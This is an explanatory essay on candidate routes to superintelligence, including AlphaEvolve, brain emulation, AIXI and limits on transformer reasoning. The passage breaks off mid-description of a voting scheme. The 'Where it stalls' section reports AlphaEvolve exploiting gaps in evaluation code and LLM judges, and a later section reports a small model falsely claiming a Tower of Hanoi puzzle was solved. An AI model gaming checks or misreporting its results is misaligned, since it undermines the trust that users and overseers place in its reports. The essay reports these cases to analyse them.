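For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can keep learning after it receives the problem. It generates a large set of related problems, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs reinforcement learning again on those. This can take hundreds of chip-days for one problem, but it often finds proofs that a longer search misses.

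Accurate translation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question, because the kernel checks the proof only against the Lean statement. People therefore wrote the statements for the benchmark tests by hand.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program and some evaluation code that gives any candidate a numerical score. The system then repeats a short loop:

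1. Pick a program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Ask a language model for an edit.
4. Apply the edit and run the evaluation code.
5. Store the new program and its score.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the highest scorers, because small changes to the current best program may not improve it. The language model's weights never change, so any progress is in the stored programs, which are used in later prompts.

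AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. People had already found methods with fewer than 49, but those do not work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Fast methods save time on big calculations by splitting large matrices into such blocks.

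AlphaEvolve found this method by evolving a program that searched for one, rather than by writing the method directly. The successful program took 15 edits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps. A call to a language model is slow and uses a lot of compute, but one call can produce a search program that then tests millions of candidates using little compute.

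The basic method does not seem to depend on anything only Google has. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Evolutionary coding agents are also wasteful. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds. The best program at the end was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most rounds did not contribute to it. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help.

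### How an agent's harness differs

A current coding agent also runs inside ordinary code, called a harness, but the network makes most of the decisions. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

An agent's model, given a bug to fix, might read the error message, open two files, edit one of them, run the tests and stop, or it might stop without running the tests. AlphaEvolve's model can't skip the evaluation, because the loop runs the evaluation code after every edit. AlphaEvolve's central loop sets the whole order of work in six lines, while an agent's harness may have thousands of lines that only carry out the model's requests.

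A capable agent can also write and run a loop like AlphaEvolve's, in which case even the design of the search comes from the trained weights.

### Why checking allows progress beyond human examples

All four DeepMind programs combine a proposer, which suggests something that might work, with a checker, which tests it mechanically. The coding agent can also work this way, but doesn't have to.

| System | What the network proposes | What checks it | What improves as a result |
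|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Moves and values | The rules, at the end of each game | The network's weights |
| AlphaGeometry | Extra points | The deduction engine | The current proof only |
| AlphaProof | Tactics | Lean | The network's weights |
| AlphaEvolve | Edits to a program | The user's evaluation code | The stored programs |
| Coding agent | The next action | Any tests that the model decides to run | The current piece of work |

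Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. It takes some work to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do. A checker can work even when nobody knows the answer in advance. If a network occasionally proposes something better than people have written, the checker can identify it and the system can build on it. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices, for example, could not have been in its training data, because nobody had found it.

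AlphaZero fits the pattern a little loosely because the rules determine a result only when a game ends. During a game, the program depends on its network's estimates, which training later corrects against real results.

Only AlphaZero and AlphaProof use their checked results to improve their weights. Developers of ordinary language models do something similar when they reward answers that pass a test, and Genewein and colleagues think models that reason at length are plausibly already producing better training data for their successors. An end-to-end network can therefore also benefit from proposing answers and having them checked during training, and then work without the checker, while AlphaProof still relies on Lean every time it proves a theorem.

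### Where it stalls

A checker guides the search only if it scores some proposals higher than others. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for arrangements of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. Counting the pairs that touch would have given the search little guidance, because a pair that nearly touched would count the same as a pair far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster progress. They also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly on problems without a smoothly varying score.

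A search that tries thousands of candidates is very good at finding whatever the evaluator fails to test, so a candidate can score well without solving the problem. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the evaluation code tests it only at whole numbers. The function x(x − 1) passes, because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, but at 0.5 it equals −0.25. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this kind, as well as cheap language models that they had used as judges.

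Evaluation code can also be correct but too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had evolved on the public tests of programming contests and ran them on the hidden tests that decide the real ranking. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs had improved on the public tests but not at the task. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 although its public score had risen.

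Google's work on its own data centres shows how much care a sound evaluation takes. The company wanted a better rule for deciding which machine should run each job. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, and arrived at this score for each machine:

score = −(u + m + m/u + u/m)

Here u is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would take half of each scores −3, while one that would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, so the rule avoids filling a machine's memory while leaving its processor idle. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then measured its effect in real data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

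Few problems come with a simulator that good, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, but customers must supply working code and their own measures of success, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a mathematical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

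Even evaluation code that scores every answer correctly cannot supply the ideas needed to find better ones. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a q × q grid. On its own, it found sets that left out roughly q log q of the q² points. When they added a hint that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more for large q, it soon found sets that came close and eventually matched the figure. The evaluation code measured set size equally well both times, so the improvement came from the hint. They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results already within reach of known methods, and is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

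Combining several systems can extend what a program can check. On a related problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a new construction, a language model called Deep Think wrote a proof that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

A superintelligence built this way would constantly face problems for which nobody had written a checker. A language model can write evaluation code too, but something still has to check whether that code measures the right thing.

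## Designs copied from the brain, and designs without trained networks

All the systems described so far that do well on hard tasks contain a trained network. When Bostrom compared routes to superintelligence in 2014, it was much less clear that trained networks would lead. He considered five routes: artificial intelligence of any kind, whole brain emulation (a detailed working copy of a particular brain on a computer), biological enhancement of people, brain–computer interfaces, and better human networks and organisations. He thought AI would plausibly reach superintelligence first. He gave emulation some chance too, because it needs incremental engineering more than new theory, but he expected half-finished work on it to help somebody build a brain-inspired AI sooner. He considered biological enhancement clearly feasible, though probably only for weaker forms of superintelligence, and thought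 brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence.

### A learning algorithm like the cortex's

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models will never reach superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects it to come from a brain-inspired design he calls "brain-like AGI", which would copy the brain's way of learning but not what any particular brain has learned.

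In his account, the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and the same basic tissue learns to see, speak and plan. Older regions such as the brainstem and hypothalamus supply the goals through largely innate circuits that reward things like food and company and penalise pain. When a toddler touches a hot stove, an innate circuit produces the pain, but the cortex has to learn what a stove is and that touching one hurts. The design is therefore a kind of reinforcement learning with a world model, close to what LeCun, Silver and Sutton want, but nobody knows the cortex's algorithm.

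He argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 775 megabytes. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes therefore cannot list the connections and must encode rules for growing and learning them.

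Byrnes also argues that a single brain design, which has evolved little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, allowed humans to invent farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these has much to do with survival on the African savannah. A person learning to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without needing a redesigned brain. Byrnes concludes that a single AI design could also learn any job by itself.

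A simple algorithm can still be hard to find, though. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes's post that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet it took many years of research to develop. Another commenter pointed out that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations, each difficult to discover. Science also took large populations and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, not just individual brains. The argument from science therefore shows that brains like ours are sufficient for science when they have a culture to learn from, but not that the cortex is the only kind of learner that could do it.

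Some readers think AI researchers may have found the algorithm already. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (older brain structures that help select actions), wrote that the cortex and a transformer seem to do roughly the same thing, building a huge predictive model of the world. On that view, the missing parts are the older regions, and human-level AI would be a language model with some additions. Another reader quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Brain cells cannot run backpropagation the way computers do, so a familiar method might look different in living tissue. The reader who quoted Millidge also noted that several different architectures match transformers without clearly beating them, and took this as a sign that scale matters more than design. Someone else objected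 that these architectures might all share a weakness in their overall approach.

Like Sutton, Byrnes thinks imitation is the important difference. A person who hears a sentence they don't understand may say "huh?", whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it. He also notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not. But networks trained in other ways can do a little of this. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel rewarded groups of networks for cooperating in a simulated world, and the networks developed a simple code whose symbols they could combine. The example of the Nicaraguan children is therefore much stronger evidence against learning by imitation than against neural networks in general.

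Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories of the cortical layers contradict one another, and that the simulations supporting some of them are toy models with no practical use. Other researchers borrow the brain's organisation more loosely. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, proposes separate modules for sight, sound and language that send predictions back to one another. Unlike Byrnes, who starts from the similarities between brain regions, she starts from their specialisation. Her modules are trained networks, and her experiment tested only the internal representations of a language model.

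It is hard to know how much the lack of results should count against him, because he expects a partial understanding of the cortex to produce nothing impressive. One commenter objected that evolution built the brain through many small changes that were each useful, so a partial copy ought to be useful too. Another answered that a piece-by-piece copy of a modern steam engine might not run until you added the last piece.

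### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would not require anyone to understand the cortex's algorithm, because it copies the result of the learning. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a process that runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons while an animal senses and acts.
2. After its death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope.
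3. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.
4. Modellers give the neurons and connections electrical properties, and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings.
5. They run the model in a virtual or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

An emulation has to produce the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

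The largest complete wiring diagram is of a male fruit fly. It covers more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (September 2026). The table compares the fly with the other animals researchers study most.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in about ten datasets | Basic behaviours in a virtual body |
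| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% | Tests of computing capacity |

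The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of them.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains the fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each neuron follows a simple rule. Its voltage rises or falls as signals arrive, and leaks back towards a resting level between signals. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses (contact points) between two neurons, multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain, and it is negative if the connection is inhibitory.

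Suppose each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts and a neuron fires once it is 7 millivolts above rest. A signal through 20 synapses adds 6 millivolts, which is not enough. If another signal arrives through five more synapses at the same moment, the total is 7.5 millivolts and the neuron fires. An inhibitory signal through five synapses would bring the total back down to 6 millivolts and keep the neuron from firing.

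With only this, activity in the model's sugar-sensing neurons spread to the neurons that make a fly feed, which is impressive for a model with one fitted constant. But a wiring diagram leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, the delays between neurons and the neurons' own electrical properties. The connections in this model also never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn. An article by MIT's McGovern Institute quotes a neuroscientist who says wiring alone is not enough to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

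The fly may also be an unusually easy case. Mineault notes that its wiring varies little between individuals and determines much of its behavior, whereas what a mammal's cortex does depends more on learning.

Lifelike behaviour can make such models look better than they are. After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find, and in most of them the wiring did not carry signals all the way from the senses to movement. The creator of one game-playing fly said it had overtrained on a single track. Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's output into leg movements (Tuthill 2026, *The digital sphinx*). The result walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs, so a realistic walk is not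 evidence that a brain model is faithful.

That matters for the claims of Eon Systems, a start-up that says it has linked a fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model comes from Shiu's 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the link to the body, which is the new part. Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years. Nobody is close to finishing the map it would need, since current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2–3% of the total.

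### The distance to a human brain

A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as the male fly map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and around $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes newer methods that might map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, which a rich country could afford. However, nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a whole mouse brain.

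Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that a human-scale simulation needs one to three petabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations a second. Leading AI chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so that much memory would take between 3,500 and 10,500 chips. Large AI data centres have more than that, although passing signals between the chips fast enough is difficult. If the behaviour of individual molecules turns out to matter, the requirements would be far higher.

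Recording a brain's activity is harder to scale than mapping its wiring, because scientists can spend years scanning a dead brain but have to record a living one while it works. In mice they can follow about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain, and they have not recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal, even the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its activity, and then apply what they learn to large brains. The worm gives reason for caution, since biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 and there is still no faithful emulation of its roughly 300 neurons.

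The Asimov Press essay forecasts a human brain emulation in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Both draw on the same 2025 study, so the forecasts are not independent. A perfect emulation of one person would be only as intelligent as that person. Running it faster and copying it could make it more capable, but any human-level program has those advantages.

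### AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that Genewein and colleagues use as an upper limit, needs neither a brain nor a training set. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. At step k, it chooses its action a like this:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each e is what the agent perceives at one step, including a reward r, and m is the last step it plans for. The final sum runs over every program q that would produce these perceptions in response to these actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The alternating "max" and "Σ" mean that the agent averages over what might happen and picks the best action at every future step.

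Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The short program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for the right. The long one predicts nothing for left and 3 for right. An agent that cares only about the next reward expects 0.8 from left and 0.6 from right, so it presses left. If it gets nothing, the short program was wrong, and the agent presses right from then on.

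No computer can run AIXI because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones do. Hutter also described a version that limits the length and running time of the programs, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text. A computer that tested 10^18 of them every second would need 40,000 years to choose one action.

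Practical approximations therefore consider far fewer explanations. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter, David Silver and two colleagues built an agent that predicts each new bit from patterns in the most recent ones and plans with a tree search. It learned noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man without being told the rules. These are toy problems by current standards, and short patterns of recent bits represent a photograph or a proof poorly. AlphaZero, which Silver worked on later, used a related tree search with a trained network in place of the pattern-matcher.

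AIXI is more useful as a theory. Its prediction method, which Ray Solomonoff invented, has a guaranteed limit on error. If a program of K bits generates the data, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence runs. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 350, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero. Good actions are harder to guarantee, because one bad action can ruin every later opportunity. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can behave terribly if the programming language used to measure program length is badly chosen. AIXI can therefore be called an upper limit only relative to that choice of language, and the theory doesn't identify which practical program comes closest to it.

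### Cognitive architectures and probabilistic programs

A cognitive architecture is a fixed framework of memories and reasoning procedures that its designers intend to support every kind of thinking. Soar, an architecture from the 1980s, uses if-then rules to work through goals. In a US military exercise in 1997, a Soar program with more than 5,000 rules flew hundreds of simulated aircraft missions. But people had written those rules for that job, and the program could not have learned an unrelated one, such as running a hospital.

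OpenCog Hyperon, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, stores facts, rules and programs together in one large graph. Programs written in its language, MeTTa, can inspect and rewrite parts of the graph, including themselves. Several methods work on this graph, including neural networks, logic that handles uncertainty, and evolutionary search for programs. Goertzel expects that when one method gets stuck, another can help it, which he calls "cognitive synergy".

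Its uncertain logic shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this approach. Suppose the graph records that 95% of students are adults, that 70% of adults have jobs, and that 10% of other people do. The system can estimate that 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 67% of students have jobs, though nobody entered that figure. But the calculation assumes that adult students are as likely to work as other adults. A system with millions of such facts would need rules for deciding which assumptions are safe, and nobody has found a general way to write them.

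Goertzel and his colleagues presented Hyperon in 2023 as a framework for AGI "at the human level and beyond". They have built mostly its programming language, its graph store and small demonstrations, and have no publicly known results comparable to those of AlphaProof or a current language model. The planned system also includes neural networks, so if it succeeded, it would do so as a hybrid.

Probabilistic programs have produced a better result. Such a program describes how data could have arisen, including the random steps, and an inference procedure works backwards from the data to the likely causes. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum wrote one that treats a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After seeing one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, it matched new drawings to them with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people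 and 8% for the best neural network tested. The program could learn from so little because the researchers had built in knowledge of how people draw. That knowledge does not help with recognising faces or understanding contracts, and each new field would need its own program. Byrnes describes probabilistic programming as a field that most people ignore, with a few benchmark wins and niche products.

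### Too little money or too few results

Companies spend vastly more on trained networks than on all of these designs together, so the designs' advocates can argue that the comparison is unfair. This argument is strongest for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. A half-finished brain map has almost no commercial value, so companies would neglect the field even if it were certain to succeed eventually. More money would clearly buy larger maps, but researchers still might not learn how to turn them into working minds. The European Union's Human Brain Project, for example, had a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years and produced useful data and tools, but no emulated brain.

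A lack of funding is a weaker explanation for why no one has found a cortex-like algorithm. Byrnes himself says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns, but he argues that good, simple ideas can still arrive late, as wheels on suitcases did. That is possible, but it doesn't help an investor choose which of the dozens of theories to fund. AIXI's obstacle is mathematical, so no amount of funding would remove it.

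Neural networks were a neglected field too until 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its creators had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Large investments followed, and continued because bigger networks did better. The developers of Hyperon and the older cognitive architectures have had far longer than AlexNet's creators did to produce a similar result. A small system that learned many different tasks from less data than a network of the same cost, and improved as it grew, would be enough to attract large investments, even if it didn't beat the best language models.

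## Whether networks can reason exactly over many steps

None of the designs without trained networks is nearly as capable as a current language model. The case for replacing networks, or for adding symbolic parts to them, therefore depends largely on finding something that networks cannot do. A leading candidate is carrying out a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake spoils the result.

LeCun argues that language models must fail at such chains because their errors compound. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is:

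P = (1 − e)^n

Researchers often test exact multi-step reasoning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for d discs takes 2^d − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, so a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million to have a 50% chance of success.

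The formula treats every error as final. Lawsen (2025) objects in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that it assumes a model cannot recognise its limitations and adapt to them. If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong but detects and corrects 90% of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to one in 10,000, and its chance of solving ten discs rises from 36% to 90%. The uncorrected errors still compound, but the model can handle tasks ten times as long. Computers rely on error-correcting codes in the same way, to restore bits that memory chips and network cables corrupt all the time.

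Models do not always detect their own mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes an attempt at the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small language model. After 22 correct moves, the model placed disc 5 on the smaller disc 3, which is illegal. It made more illegal moves and at move 63 reported that all the discs had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

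### What a transformer can compute in principle

Mathematicians have studied which problems a transformer could solve without mistakes if it had the best possible weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces each token, however long the input is. Within each layer, it performs a huge number of operations in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on, so a single gate can tell whether most of a million bits are ones.

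Following a ball under five cups is harder. The ball's position after each swap depends on where it was before, so the swaps seem to need tracking one at a time. Most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for arbitrarily long sequences, but nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) supports this belief with an experiment in which transformers had to combine long series of rearrangements of five items. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was usually about 20%, no better than guessing.

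The result assumes that the numbers inside the network have few digits compared with the length of the input, although *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reached the same conclusion for far greater precision than any real network uses. The result also concerns perfect solutions on inputs of unlimited length, so a network with many layers may still follow 20 swaps perfectly and fail only at 2,000.

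Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the restriction, because each new token starts another pass through the layers and can build on the tokens before it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the number of written steps matters for an input of n tokens:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can compute | Example |
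|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Whether most bits are ones |
| About log n | At most what a computer with very little memory can | No known reasoning problem that needs it |
| About n | At least anything a machine with a fixed number of states can | The ball under the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P | Solving a system of linear equations |

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal made a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, to show that transformers can solve every problem in P. For each step of the machine, the transformer outputs one token that records the symbol written and the direction moved, rather than storing the tape itself. Attention adds up the past moves to find the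 machine's current position, then retrieves the latest symbol at that position. Imitating a 500-step run therefore takes about 500 tokens, plus a few for the answer.

With this method, working out whether one place can be reached from another along one-way streets takes up to about n² tokens for an input of length n, or roughly a million for an input of length 1,000. The proof uses a slightly idealised transformer. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that small choices in how theorists model attention and precision can significantly change what a transformer can compute.

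The two theorems have different consequences for training. If no weights can solve a problem in one pass, no training method will find them, so the TC⁰ limit applies to every model that answers immediately. But the result about P shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may still be unable to learn to use its written steps well. The proof also assumes that the network computes every step exactly, which LeCun doubts.

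Belle and Marcus consider a separate logical solver unavoidable. The TC⁰ limit is the closest thing they have to a proof, but it doesn't apply to models that reason at length before answering, as all the leading models now do.

Engineers can also loosen the limit by changing the layers. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a language model with seven billion weights in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running state from one token to the next. Each token multiplies the state by a matrix of this form:

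α(I − 2βkkᵀ)

I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a list of numbers of length one that the network computes from the token, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. If both are close to 1 and k is (0.71, −0.71), the matrix is close to

| 0 | 1 |
|---|---|
| **1** | **0** |

which swaps two entries of the state, just as a hand swaps two cups. A recurrent layer can therefore follow the ball as it reads, without writing anything down. The model reached the same score on a broad knowledge exam as a comparable transformer after 49% fewer training tokens. Despite the name, Olmo Hybrid has no symbolic part, so it shows that a better network can overcome a weakness of transformers without hand-written rules.

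### Small changes to easy problems

The theorems don't establish how well models reason once trained, and two studies from Apple made the most influential case that they reason badly. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers without changing the steps of the solution. A system that had learned the method should do equally well whether Sophie has 31 blocks or 47. But the models' scores varied from one version to another, and generally fell when the numbers changed.

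Adding irrelevant information reduced accuracy more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. These problems take only a few steps, so compounding errors cannot explain the failures. The models chose a wrong step, probably because the numbers in school problems usually matter. This is close to Marcus's complaint that networks do not learn rules that hold for any value of a variable. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the weakest were very small.

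### The Illusion of Thinking

Several of the same researchers then tested models that reason at length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, and a simulator checked every move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and most of them could write up to 64,000 tokens. The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

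On the easiest puzzles, models that answered without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped with medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference, so they failed even when they only had to follow instructions.

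Compounding errors could explain a sudden collapse. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so under the compounding formula it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves six discs 80% of the time would solve seven 64% of the time, eight 41%, nine 17% and ten 3%. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight discs in 18.2% of its attempts, which implies that it got about 99.3% of its moves right. The formula then predicts a 3% success rate for nine discs, where Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse.

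Other results fit the formula badly, because a constant error rate would not produce such differences. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules, it could not get past about four moves of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training, which would mean they rely partly on familiarity and not only on a general method.

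Marcus treated the study as a vindication of his long-held argument that language models cannot replace well-specified conventional algorithms. The Tower of Hanoi has had a simple algorithm for over a century.

### The replies to Apple

Lawsen's comment became the best-known reply. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Marcus dismisses the piece as an error-ridden joke. But it did identify a serious mistake by Apple, which had counted models' failures against them on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people.

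Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for at most 12 or 13 discs. But, as he admits, the models failed well below that number. He suggests that they stopped before reaching the limit, and quotes one that cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early cannot explain illegal moves near the start. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, and reported that with eight discs the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255.

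In one test, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models could usually write a short function in the programming language Lua that printed the solution for 15 discs. So they knew the method but could not carry it out step by step themselves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still struggled with about eight discs or more. Two copies working on the puzzle in conversation did even worse, often moving discs back and forth in endless loops of legal moves.

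The results were very different in River Crossing. With a boat for four, the model reliably brought 100 pairs across, which can take 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those puzzles can be solved in 11 moves or fewer, but they require careful search because very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

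### A million moves without an error

Before the end of 2025, a much weaker model had completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without long reasoning, and put it inside a program that worked like this:

1. The program gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and asks for one move and the new position.
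2. It asks the same question at least three times, in separate calls.
3. It throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format.
4. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, then accepts that answer and goes on to the next move.

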